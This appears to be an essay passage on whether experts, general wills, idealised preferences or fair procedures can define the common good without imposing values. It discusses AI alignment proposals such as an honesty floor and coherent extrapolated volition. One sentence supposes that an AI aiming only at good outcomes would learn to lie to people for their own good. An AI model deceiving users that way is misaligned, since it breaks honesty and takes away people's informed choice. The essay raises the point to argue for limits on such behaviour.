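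Doctors can supply every number in the table, but the planner cannot learn which row to use from further research on the treatments. A minister who says the evidence requires the first programme has chosen a row without admitting it. Her doctors can tell her only that she should pick the first programme if she wants the most years.

Better facts can sometimes resolve such a disagreement, though. Suppose the doctors discover that 0.4 years was only an average, and that the second programme would give 10 of the 100 people 4 years each and the other 90 nothing. Each programme then helps 10 people, the first helps them more, and the second is not better on any row of the table. Some apparent conflicts of values probably rest on an average of this kind, which is a good reason to consult the experts before arguing about ends.

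There may also be a fact about which row is right, and moral philosophers may be able to discover it, but they haven't agreed on an answer. Finnis would probably say that several choices here are reasonable and that somebody has to make one.

### Can a fact impose anything?

The third premise looks true in the scurvy case because the sailors want to stay healthy. They share the doctor's standard and lack only his knowledge. But suppose a cardiologist tells a mountaineer with a weak heart that her next climb has a one in twenty chance of killing her. She believes him and wants to go anyway, because she would rather risk an early death than give up the mountains. The risk estimate is not a value judgment, but if the cardiologist stops her, he decides for her by a standard she rejects, that safety matters more than the climb.

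A follower of Plato could reply that the standard is also a fact, so it belongs to nobody in particular. If staying at home really is better for the mountaineer, the cardiologist imposes the truth and not his own opinion. But someone can still impose a correct standard on others, as the case of Schumpeter's two Americans showed, so the truth of the standard helps the cardiologist only if it makes his decision legitimate.

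### What makes the expert the boss?

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He defended an answer he had first given many years earlier, the service conception. Suppose a town's water sometimes carries bacteria, and the water board tells residents when to boil it. The residents already have reason to avoid getting ill. If those who judge by smell boil the water on 60% of the dangerous days, and those who obey the board do so on 95%, residents follow their own reasons better by obeying. On Raz's account, this is the normal way to show that the board has authority over them. The board's order also replaces their own judgment about whether to boil the water, because a resident who obeys only when the water smells odd loses most of the benefit.

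*The Service Conception*, an article on this theory, sets out this condition, known as the normal justification thesis. A further condition, independence, limits authority to matters where getting things right is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might have a better record than young people who choose their own partners, but few of us would conclude that she has the right to tell them whom to marry. Authority can also vary from person to person. Raz thought that a government's rulings on drug safety might not bind an expert pharmacologist.

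Estlund calls the step from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know exactly what is wrong with a patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) adds that knowing better can't justify coercing people, partly because they may not accept that you know better. He imagines that one religion is true, including its political implications. If knowledge brings authority, its followers should rule everyone, even people who sincerely think the religion false. Estlund thinks that even if the pope has direct knowledge of God's will, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

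Estlund holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He disqualifies the views of people who are crazy or vicious, or who believe that their own race has a right to rule others, because if everybody had a veto, Nazis could block any decent law. A mistaken view can still qualify. Raz, among others, has attacked requirements of this sort.

The economist Bryan Caplan also disputed the point in a 2006 exchange with Estlund in the online magazine Cato Unbound. Estlund argued that reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates have superior judgement, and that this is enough to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept rule by either group. Caplan objected that a majority bosses people about just as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed, but replied in *On Bosses* that he has nothing against legitimate bosses,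 and that knowing best isn't enough to make someone one. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes very close to a circular defence of democracy.

Caplan is right that a majority needs a justification too, but this doesn't show that the experts have one. His charge of circularity is more serious, because Estlund has to say which points of view qualify, and the people he leaves out will see his list as another standard they reject.

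Raz has a better reply. He can agree that knowledge alone gives nobody authority. On his view, the water board has authority because the residents do better by obeying it, and because doing well on this matter is more important than deciding for themselves. This is the link between knowledge and authority that Estlund finds missing. The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks the link is too weak. Suppose you would save more sensibly for retirement if you treated an investment adviser's instructions as orders. It might be wise to obey her, but you would hardly wrong her by buying a boat instead.

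Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that this account can't explain why democratic decisions are more likely to be sound than others, or why they might give people moral reasons to comply apart from their good results. If so, an elected council and an unelected committee with the same record of good decisions would have an equal claim to obedience. Someone who shares Plato's view of the sailors may not see this as a flaw.

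The religious case is harder for Raz than the water board. If God's commands apply to everyone and the pope understands them best, atheists would better follow the reasons that apply to them by obeying him. Raz could answer that deciding one's faith for oneself matters more than getting it right. Many people would agree, but a medieval inquisitor would have said that no mistake matters more than one about salvation. So the independence condition depends on a value that some people reject. Raz could also say that an authority is useful only to people who can identify it, and the atheists have no way to do so.

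### Who certifies the experts?

John Stuart Mill thought that the wiser or better of two people has a claim to greater weight, but he admitted that it is difficult to find out which one that is. When people agree on the aim, they can usually identify the wiser person by results, just as passengers can notice which captains reach port without understanding navigation. But those results won't help people who disagree about the aim itself.

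In *Utilitarianism*, Mill also proposed a test for ends, by which the better of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone who has experienced both prefers. The test works tolerably well for wine and perhaps for poetry, but it can't compare a whole life without children to a life with them, because nobody can live both. It doesn't help with the health budget either, because one group would gain five years and a different group would gain five months.

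When people disagree about ends, each side tends to recognise its own experts. A health economist and a bishop may both be very good at their jobs, but whoever appoints one of them to run the budget has probably also chosen a set of priorities. Letting a profession certify its own members doesn't solve this, because someone still has to choose the profession. People also can't rely on an expert to avoid judging for themselves. Residents can check the water board's record without knowing any microbiology, but a citizen deciding whom to trust on weighing years of life against numbers of people must first have some view about how to weigh them.

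### A fixed floor for AI models

An AI developer can train a model towards the answers that people prefer, as in RLHF, or towards something that doesn't depend on their approval. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue for the second. People say that they want accurate and honest systems, but when they rate answers they tend to reward agreement, so training on their ratings produces flattery. Kazeev and Phan also think that many common values do harm. They cite surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable, and in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. (The European figure shows what people think works, which isn't the same as what they approve of.)

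Kazeev and Phan would hold every model to a floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and they propose ways to test each without asking what people like:

- For competence, evaluators check results, such as whether a business plan produces a viable business.
- For accuracy, they compare the model's forecasts and stated confidence with what turns out to be true.
- For honesty, they check whether the confidence a model expresses matches its own internal probabilities.
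- For lawfulness, they look at whether rules apply predictably and impersonally. A model should not help users to pay bribes or fabricate evidence.

Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how a model may pursue it. The model can always refuse if it finds no acceptable answer. These limits matter because a model that aimed only at good results would learn to lie to people for their own good. For instance, patients who overestimate a treatment's chances may take it more faithfully, so exaggerating could improve results. The floor lets the model choose what to emphasise, as an honest doctor does, but not invent anything. If a law requires it to leave something out, as the European "right to be forgotten" can, it should omit as little as possible and say so where that is legal. Kazeev and Phan accept that developers can't enforce all this absolutely. A model might write a persuasive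 sales pitch, but it shouldn't make up a customer's testimonial.

Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan leave room for disagreement. They think a model should adapt to local language and customs, and should present the range of reasonable views on questions such as growth versus conservation. In the health budget case, it would presumably report the totals of 50 and 40 years and explain why people might prefer either programme. They describe the floor as "an objectivity of means, not of ends", arguing that almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate information and predictable rules. For the same reason, they don't define it by idealised preferences.

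Kazeev and Phan also consider the objection that the floor is itself a bundle of post-Enlightenment Western values presented as universal. They grant that any defence they give comes from within a tradition, but reply that the values in the floor have external tests. One can check accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against the speaker's own beliefs, and lawfulness against how predictably rules apply. They think views about gender roles have no such test, so a developer could only add up people's opinions. They concede that preferring external tests also comes from a tradition, but say that AI researchers already accept this preference in practice.

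This reply explains how to measure accuracy and honesty, but not why they should come first. Suppose a family asks a doctor not to tell their grandmother that she has cancer. The family and the doctor agree about the diagnosis but disagree about whether honesty matters more than sparing her distress. No benchmark for accuracy can settle that disagreement, and the family doesn't have to put honesty first just because AI researchers agree that it should be.

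The floor may also exclude less than Kazeev and Phan want. They object to models that endorse hitting children, and report that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary and that it is legal at home in over 130 jurisdictions. But a model could apparently give accurate, honest and lawful advice to a parent who wants to smack a child, as long as it reported the harms. Kazeev and Phan say that separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers would remain. A developer who sets those limits has to judge which harms matter enough. That is a judgement about ends, though it seems a good one to make about smacking.

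Kazeev and Phan answer those who want a more democratic method by noting that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a fair process doesn't guarantee good norms. That is true, but Estlund would point out that writing down good norms doesn't give anyone authority. Perhaps their best answer to him is their proposal that developers publish each version of the floor with reasons and let researchers, regulators and affected communities challenge it.

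### Training AI to help people flourish

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) are more ambitious about ends. The group, who work at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI researchers have concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychologists once concentrated on mental illness. They want developers to train models that actively support human flourishing, just as doctors should promote health as well as fight disease. Their proposals include following users over long periods to see whether a model helps them grow or makes them dependent on it.

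To do this, a developer needs some idea of what flourishing is. Laukkonen and colleagues sort the main theories into four families, which identify a good life with happiness, with getting what one wants, with a list of goods such as friendship and achievement, or with developing virtues and other human capacities. They would combine the four instead of choosing between them, because virtues help people achieve things, and achievements tend to make them happy. That is often true, but a novelist might be miserable while she writes, produce superb books, and keep thinking about giving up. A model should probably encourage her to stop if happiness is what matters, but it should encourage her to go on if excellence matters most. Combining the theories doesn't determine how much weight the model should give each.

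Laukkonen and colleagues would leave such questions to users and communities as far as possible. They distinguish guidance that a user has consented to from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the user's goals. Suppose a man asks his AI model to stop him from shopping online after midnight, and at one in the morning he tells it to buy a drum kit. If the model refuses, it overrides his preference, but it applies a standard that he chose and may well still accept in the morning. If the AI company had set the same rule for all its customers without asking, it would have imposed a value on those who think adults should be free to shop at any hour.

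If experts need people's consent, they act as advisers, and the view is much less controversial. But consent can't cover everything. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "view from nowhere" from which to align a model, and that many people will find any particular choice less than ideal or even harmful. They note that some values, such as safety and the ability to form relationships, recur across many cultures, but that even these aren't universal. They therefore want many separate bodies to oversee AI systems. They leave open who has the standing to define flourishing and when a model may resist what a user says he wants.

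A language model might also serve as the expert. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models could offer a "view from everywhere", because they have learned from the writings of many kinds of people and have no class, race or bank balance of their own. He presents this as a hypothesis, and warns that a model's talk of rights and tolerance may reflect one historical morality rather than a neutral baseline.

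Even a perfectly impartial judge would have to decide what to count. Neuman notes that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but reached different principles. In the health budget case, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 110 patients can expect about 0.45 extra years from the first programme and 0.36 from the second. But her chance of gaining anything is 9% with the first and 91% with the second, and not knowing who she is doesn't help her decide which figure to care about.

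## The view that the common good is what people share, or would share on reflection

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), looked for the common good in what citizens want rather than in what experts know. He thought that people need a state because their interests clash, but that those interests must also overlap somewhere, or no society could exist. He took this overlap to be the common good. A government that acts only on what everyone already wants seems to impose nothing on anyone.

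### Rousseau's general will

Rousseau distinguished the general will, which considers only the common interest, from the will of all, which is the sum of what people want for themselves. He thought one could get the general will from the will of all by removing the private differences that cancel one another. He didn't explain the arithmetic very clearly, but one can read it like this. Five villagers must decide how many days a year each of them will spend mending the roads, and ten days would best serve their shared interest. The carter, who is always on the road, wants 14 days, and the shepherd, who rarely leaves his hill, wants 6. The miller wants 12, the weaver 8 and the priest 10. Their private differences from ten are +4, −4, +2, −2 and 0, which add up to zero, so the average is ten. Ten would also win a majority vote against any other number.

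Rousseau thought this works only if citizens are well informed and make up their own minds. If the carter, the miller and the priest meet beforehand and agree to vote for 14, they outvote the other two, and the village adopts what the carter wanted for himself. Rousseau therefore wanted no factions or, failing that, many of about the same size. He supposed that citizens would not communicate before they voted, which would rule out much of democratic debate.

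Private interests may not cancel out even when nobody conspires. In a village of four carters and one shepherd, the average number of days of digging they ask for will probably be too high. Rousseau's partial answer is that the general will must come from all and apply to all. A law that made only the shepherd dig would therefore not express the general will. Because the carters must dig too, each has a reason not to ask for forty days.

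A law can apply to everyone and still burden some people more than others. If all shops must close on Sundays, a Jewish shopkeeper who already closes on Saturdays loses a second day's trade, while his Christian neighbour would have closed on Sunday anyway.

### The citizen who loses the vote

Rousseau argues that the founding agreement needs everyone's consent, because a majority has no right to bind people who never accepted majority voting. After that, the majority binds the rest. He still wants near-unanimity on grave questions, but accepts a majority of one when a decision can't wait.

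Rousseau had to explain how someone can be free while obeying a law he voted against. He argued that citizens in an assembly vote on whether a proposal agrees with the general will, not on whether they like it. On this view, a citizen who is outvoted was mistaken about the general will. Since the general will is also his own lasting will as a citizen, Rousseau concluded that such a person would have been less free if he had won.

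Sometimes this is quite plausible. Suppose the weaver votes against a new well because she thinks the old one is clean, and the majority knows that it isn't. She wants clean water as much as anyone, so she will probably be glad that she lost. But suppose she knows the water is dirty and votes no because she thinks the village should feed its orphans first. The majority's vote doesn't show that she is wrong. The vote count is some evidence about the common interest if the others asked themselves Rousseau's question, but hardly any if they voted for whatever suited them. Rousseau more or less admits this when he says that his argument presupposes a majority that still has the qualities of the general will, and that without one, nobody can be free whichever side he takes.

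### Berlin's objection, and a defence of Rousseau

Rousseau also wrote that the community will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, and that this means only that he "will be forced to be free". The phrase has worried readers ever since, and Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* helps to explain why. Berlin separates claims that are easy to run together:

1. I know what is good for you better than you do, and may sometimes coerce you for the sake of it.
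2. You would not resist me if you were rational and understood your interests as I do.
3. Your "real" self already wants what I am making you do, so I am not coercing you.

Berlin accepted that the first claim is sometimes true, as in matters of public health, and thought it implies at most the second. He called the third a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what a person would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. A ruler who believes it can bully or torture people on behalf of their real selves. He may also decide that their real self is something larger than they are, such as a church, a race or a state.

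The third claim, that I really want whatever is good for me, would make the sceptic's complaint impossible to state. Someone who serves my good could not then override my preference or decide for me by a standard I reject, even if I fought them. Nobody could impose the common good on anyone, but only because of how we had defined "want".

Rousseau's defenders can point out that the phrase "forced to be free" follows his discussion of a citizen who wants the rights of citizenship without the duties. Suppose the shepherd agrees that everyone should mend the roads and takes his sheep to market on them, but stays at home on digging days. He supports the rule and wants an exception for himself, so those who make him dig are applying a standard he shares, and we don't need to imagine a hidden self that longs to dig. Nagel, following Hobbes, found this sort of coercion unproblematic. Rousseau adds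 that such compulsion protects each citizen from depending on anyone else's favour. He also held that the people may lend their power to a ruler but never their will, so no ruler can announce what the citizens really want.

This is a good defence of forcing the shepherd, but it doesn't cover sincere dissenters. A Quaker who refuses to join the militia thinks nobody should fight, so he isn't hoping others will fight for him. Rousseau held that a citizen ought to die if the state needs him to, and made the community the sole judge of how much of each person's liberty it needs to control. If the community drafts the Quaker, it imposes its values on him in the strict sense.

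Rousseau might reply that the Quaker has consented to the founding agreement by living in the country. David Hume had already answered a similar argument in 1748. He compared it to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

### What everybody actually agrees to

A more cautious approach counts only the agreement that people express. In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament vote on each public expense together with the taxes to pay for it, and approve both only if everyone, or nearly everyone, voted in favour.

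Suppose three neighbours are thinking of putting up a streetlight that would cost 90 a year. It is worth 60 a year to Dora, 50 to Emil and 10 to Flora, which makes 120 altogether, so there is a gain of 30 to be had. How the gain falls depends on who pays:

| | Value of the light | Gain if each pays 30 | Gain if they pay 45, 37.5 and 7.5 | Gain if they pay 50, 40 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 60 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
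| Emil | 50 | 20 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Flora | 10 | −20 | 2.5 | 10 |

With equal shares and majority rule, Dora and Emil would outvote Flora, and she would lose 20 a year. Under Wicksell's rule she can refuse, and the others have to make her a better offer. If Dora pays 45, Emil 37.5 and Flora 7.5, all three are better off with the light. They don't need to share any values, or even to want the light for the same reason.

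So a common good need not override anyone's wish to do without it, contrary to the claim that every common good is really the good of some people at the expense of others. But the two-person argument applies again when the neighbours divide the gain, because whatever Flora saves, Dora or Emil must pay. They could pay 45, 37.5 and 7.5, so that each pays three-quarters of what the light is worth to them, or 50, 40 and nothing, so that each gains 10. Both arrangements seem fair, but Flora prefers the second and the other two prefer the first. Whichever they choose, somebody would have liked to pay less, and may also reject the idea of fairness behind the choice.

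They also have a reason to lie. Suppose they agree to pay in proportion to what each says the light is worth, and Dora says 40 instead of 60. The stated total falls to 100, so each pays nine-tenths of their stated value. Dora now pays 36 instead of 45, while Emil pays 45 and Flora 9, and the light is still installed. But if Emil also understates his value, saying 30 instead of 50, the total is only 80. That is less than the light costs, so it isn't installed, even though all three could have gained from it.

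Bargaining of this kind takes time, and it gets harder as the group grows, because anyone can hold out for a larger share. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed the effort of reaching agreement against the harm that a person may suffer when others decide against her wishes. If everyone must agree, the harm disappears, but the effort is greatest. A sensible group would choose the rule that minimizes the total of the two, and for most purposes that rule would require less than unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock thought that people could unanimously accept such a rule before they knew which votes they would lose. But no country has got all its citizens to sign its constitution, so this agreement is mostly hypothetical.

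### Why a veto isn't neutral

The American political scientist Douglas Rae objected, in articles from 1969 and 1975, that unanimity favours the status quo. Suppose the streetlight is already there, and an old rule makes each neighbour pay 30. The unanimity requirement that protected Flora from an unwelcome light would then keep her paying for one, because Dora and Emil would have to agree before she could stop, and they would have no reason to.

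Rae also asked which rule would least often disappoint someone who doesn't know which side she will be on. Suppose three people vote on a proposal, and each is as likely to favour it as to oppose it, whatever the others think. Under unanimity, a voter is disappointed if she is in favour and at least one of the others is against, which has a probability of ½ × ¾ = 3/8. Under majority rule, she is disappointed only if both the others disagree with her, which has a probability of 1/4. So she does better under majority rule, at least if missing a good law is as bad for her as suffering a bad one. Someone who fears harm from the state more than she hopes for benefits won't accept that assumption, and may reasonably prefer unanimity.

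A veto also protects whatever people own when the voting starts. Held points out that it can be right for some people to lose when the starting point is unjust. This is awkward for Wicksell, because slaveholders could have vetoed abolition until somebody paid them to accept it. In 1833 the British Parliament did set aside £20 million for slave owners, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Wicksell saw the difficulty and said that just taxation presupposes a just distribution of property. But somebody has to judge whether the distribution is just, and those who benefit from it are unlikely to agree that it is unjust.

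### What people would want if they knew more

Unanimity counts people's preferences as they are, including those that rest on mistakes. Flora may value the light at only 10 because she hasn't heard that two people broke their ankles on the corner last winter. Many philosophers and economists have therefore turned to idealised preferences, meaning what people would want with better information and more reflection. Using these preferences would remove some conflicts. If Flora learned about the injuries and came to value the light at 35, she would vote for it even with equal shares.

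The economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein apply this idea to everyday decisions. In a 2003 article they called a choice inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited powers of thought and full self-control. In *Nudge* (2008) they recommend arranging options so that people choose better by their own judgment, without removing any options. For example, an employer can enrol new staff in a pension plan automatically and let them opt out.

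Robert Sugden, a British economist, objects that there may be no definite preference left once we have removed the errors. Suppose a man takes cake if the cafeteria displays the cake first, and fruit if it displays the fruit first. He knows what is in the cake and how he will feel afterwards, and he makes no error in reasoning. His appetite just depends on what he sees first. Thaler and Sunstein would have the cafeteria put the fruit first, but it is hard to say which of his two choices is the mistake. Sugden thinks that those who correct such choices imagine a rational agent trapped inside the man, who knows what he really wants. If there is no such agent, anyone who says that the man really prefers fruit is attributing their own preference for health to him.

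This objection is strong against people who correct how others weigh things, but weak against people who correct a mistake of fact. If a friend with a peanut allergy wants satay because she doesn't know it contains peanuts, her informed preference is better than her uninformed one, and she will thank us for telling her. Self-control is a harder case. A smoker who has tried to quit four times can fairly say that he smokes against his own judgement. But another smoker may enjoy cigarettes, know the risks and never have tried to quit, and a campaigner who says he would quit if he had more willpower is probably describing what she would do.

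### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, asked what a machine far more intelligent than people should try to do. He didn't want its programmers to write down their own moral principles, because those might be wrong and nobody could correct them later. He proposed instead that the AI work out what people across the whole human species would want under better conditions, and act where their wishes agree.

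His simplest example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to have box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew. For harder questions, the AI would extend Fred's wishes in several ways:

1. It would ask what he would want if he knew more, as with the boxes.
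2. It would ask what he would want if he thought faster or longer. Fred may plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and see a simpler way after another week of thought.
3. It would take account of the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve, and says that he only wants to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. The AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.
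4. It would imagine him growing up further together with other people, since people change one another's minds.
5. It would leave out any desire that he would not want it to count.

The AI would do this for everyone and look for wishes that many people's volitions share. Yudkowsky expected three things to make the results less reliable. A volition has "spread" if nobody can predict it, as when Fred's choice depends on chance events. It has "muddle" if it contradicts itself, as Fred's would if he might refuse a banana when he has one and complain when he doesn't. Its "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the present Fred, and at a great distance he couldn't make sense of it.

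### What the AI would do when wishes conflict

Yudkowsky wanted to settle conflicts by the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so a strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled wish of 60%. He gives no formula, but if we could put numbers on the strength of wishes, 10 people with a strength of 8 would outweigh 60 people with a strength of 1, by 80 to 60. This requires comparing how strongly different people want things, which many economists doubt is possible.

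The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where humanity's wishes depend on decisions it hasn't made yet, the AI should keep the options open. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

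Ann wants the room she shares with Ben at 18 degrees, and Ben wants it at 23. If they would still disagree, equally strongly, however long they reflected, the AI has no shared wish to act on and leaves the heater alone. But the room will still have some temperature, and if the heater happens to be set to 18, Ann gets what she wants. So Rae's objection applies to an AI that waits for agreement as much as to a parliament that does.

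Yudkowsky was uneasy about this inertia himself. While finishing the essay, he decided that a large enough majority should perhaps be able to rewrite the whole process without compromising. He meant the process only as a starting point, which humanity's volition might replace with a different AI, a constitution, or nothing.

He also considered giving each individual's volition effect separately, but thought that this would fix forever the programmers' views about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. The volition of a six-month-old baby might not even include growing up. So he preferred to begin with a collective process, and asked whether critics were sure that they didn't want "a tyranny of the 95% majority". That is a reasonable thing to ask on behalf of the baby, but it means the remaining 5% may have to live by a standard they reject even after reflection.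 (The researcher Seth Baum has criticised schemes of this kind because their designers still have to decide whose wishes count.)

Berlin's worry about real selves applies here too, and Yudkowsky shares it about human rulers. He thinks Fred's disagreement settles the matter if Fred has heard the argument, and he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. He thinks an AI is different because it might predict people reliably, while humans are bad at prediction and too fond of running other people's lives. But better prediction answers only part of Berlin's objection. If the AI correctly predicts what Fred would want after a thousand years of thought, but the present Fred hears the reasons and still says no, acting on the prediction imposes a value on the present Fred.

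Yudkowsky expected cases like this. He thought the future would contain something that horrifies us, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified people in 1800, including many who wanted to abolish slavery. He wondered whether to appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop everything. This might prevent a disaster, but it would let one person's values block what everyone else would want on reflection.

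### Would reflection bring people together?

Even a perfect method of idealising preferences will identify little common good if people's preferences diverge as they reflect. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. He has some sympathy for it, but worries that it is circular, may give no definite answer, and makes people too passive.

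An example shows how the first two problems arise. Maya is unsure whether eating meat is wrong. If she visits a slaughterhouse and then reads the philosophers, she may become a vegetarian. If she first spends a year on her uncle's farm, where the animals seem content, she may not. Both versions of her end up knowing the same facts. To say which one is the ideal Maya, we need a view about how people ought to reflect. We can't leave that to the ideal Maya, because we would have to identify her first. Carlsmith concludes that, unless strong empirical assumptions hold, idealised values can't provide the authoritative standard that people hope for. Maya can decide how much to trust each version of herself, but at some point she has to choose what to value, and that choice partly makes her the person who values it.

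There are also reasons to expect agreement. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, and many quarrels that look moral are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Very capable AI advisers could correct the factual errors behind such disagreements, and might be better at moral philosophy than we are. Over the last few centuries, many societies have moved towards similar views about slavery, democracy and the position of women.

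Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that people's existing agreement is weak evidence that they would agree on reflection. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing on what they are for. People also have practical reasons to conform. For example, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, when his church was under heavy pressure from the American government. And nobody has reflected for very long, so people whose views are close now may move far apart with more reflection, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

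MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a moral truth would solve the problem. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, people might discover them and find them too strange to want to act on. If there are no such facts, different ways of reflecting may not lead to the same conclusions. Even two people who decide to maximise the total of pleasure minus pain would still have to agree on which experiences are best, and on what kinds of brain or computer could best produce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suspect that many people don't want to follow their more reflective selves. For example, you might buy your partner a birthday present even if you believe that, after centuries of ethical thought, you would spend the money on strangers instead.

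These arguments are fairly convincing on MacAskill and Moorhouse's question of whether humanity will agree on almost exactly the right use of the whole universe. A common good can require much less agreement. Dora, Emil and Flora don't need the same theory of pleasure to agree about a streetlight, and billions of people could disagree about the best possible future and still all want to avoid a plague. Yudkowsky didn't count on complete agreement, since he thought a single moral theory was unlikely to win everyone over. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, his AI would probably do little to steer humanity towards any particular future, but it might still prevent disasters. Surveys can help show how much people agree now, but not how much of that agreement would remain after a thousand years of thought.

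Anyone who bases the common good on reflection must also decide who chooses how people reflect. Suppose a devout man is willing to think hard about what his faith requires, but not about whether to keep it. If the AI reflects for him without that limit, it judges his life by a standard he rejects, even if it predicts he would end up grateful. If it respects the limit, as Yudkowsky's fifth step suggests it should, it imposes less on him but is also less likely to bring him into agreement with an atheist.

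MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people who continue to disagree. Someone who cares most about recycling could agree to stop dropping litter if a neighbour who cares most about litter starts recycling, and both would think the world had improved. On a larger scale, suppose most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, and a small group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the small group all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it hoped for. As with the streetlight, both groups could gain without sharing a standard, though the majority might come to question why it got only one galaxy.

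## The view that a fair procedure can decide without imposing

The brother and sister who asked their uncle to divide their mother's books could instead have tossed a coin for first pick and then taken turns. They wouldn't have needed to agree on whether age matters or which books are worth having. Many political philosophers think a whole society can do something similar. They expect people to go on disagreeing about what is good, so they look for terms that all of them could accept rather than the answer that is best for everyone.

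This standard is usually called public reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places it between consent and truth. A law meets the standard if its supporters can justify it to everyone it binds, using reasons those people could reasonably accept. Nobody has to actually agree to the law, so the standard is easier to meet than Wicksell's unanimity. But a correct law can still fail the standard, which Plato would have found absurd.

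### Why Rawls expected disagreement to last

John Rawls developed the most influential version of this view, mainly in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought that people who are free to think for themselves will disagree about religion and morality, even if nobody is stupid or selfish. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he called this disagreement a basic feature of democracy.

Rawls called the causes of reasonable disagreement the burdens of judgment. Suppose two doctors at the same hospice disagree about whether to legalise assisted dying. The evidence from countries that allow it is mixed. Both doctors care about patients' freedom and about protecting vulnerable people, but they weigh these differently. They would also apply the vague phrase "unbearable suffering" to different cases. One watched her father die slowly, while the other once saw a family pressure a patient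 to die sooner. They could discuss the question in good faith for a year and still disagree.

Rawls concluded that a society can stay united behind one religion or moral philosophy only if the state uses force. He gave the Inquisition as an example, but thought the same would be true of a society united behind the philosophy of Kant or Mill.

This claim about history and psychology is plausible, but by itself it shows only that a government can't keep everyone *believing* the same thing without force. A government could let people believe what they like and still base its laws on the doctrine that most of them hold. To rule that out, Rawls also needed a moral premise, much like Nagel's, that citizens shouldn't use the state's power over one another on grounds that the others could reasonably reject. He applied it to the constitution, basic rights and the main division of wealth and opportunity.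 On other matters, such as money for museums, he let citizens vote by whatever values they hold. Some critics doubt that anyone can separate these two kinds of issue, because nearly everything a government does affects somebody's rights or income.

### Agreeing on principles without agreeing on reasons

People can accept the same principle for different reasons. A Baptist may support freedom of religion because she thinks God doesn't value forced faith, a follower of Kant because he thinks people should govern their own lives, and a sceptic because religious wars are terrible. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. He distinguished it from a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in parts of sixteenth-century Europe, where each side tolerated the other only because it couldn't win. A truce ends when one side grows strong enough, whereas the Baptist would still support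 freedom of religion if Baptists became 90% of the population.

Rawls looked for principles that could attract such support by using a thought experiment from his earlier book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In it, people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or religion. Someone who doesn't know whether she is a Muslim or an atheist has no reason to favour either. Rawls thought that people in this position would choose the principles that *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out: equal basic liberties for all, fair equality of opportunity, and economic inequalities only where they benefit the worst off most.

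Nobody has ever made an agreement behind the veil, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all. So the veil can't bind people as a promise does. It works better as a check on bias, and *Unit 5*, an Oklahoma State University textbook chapter on justice, defends it on those grounds against critics who think it ignores too much of real life. A landlord who supports a housing law can ask whether he would still support it if he might turn out to be a tenant. If he wouldn't, his argument for the law probably wasn't about the common good.

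### Majority voting and the people who lose

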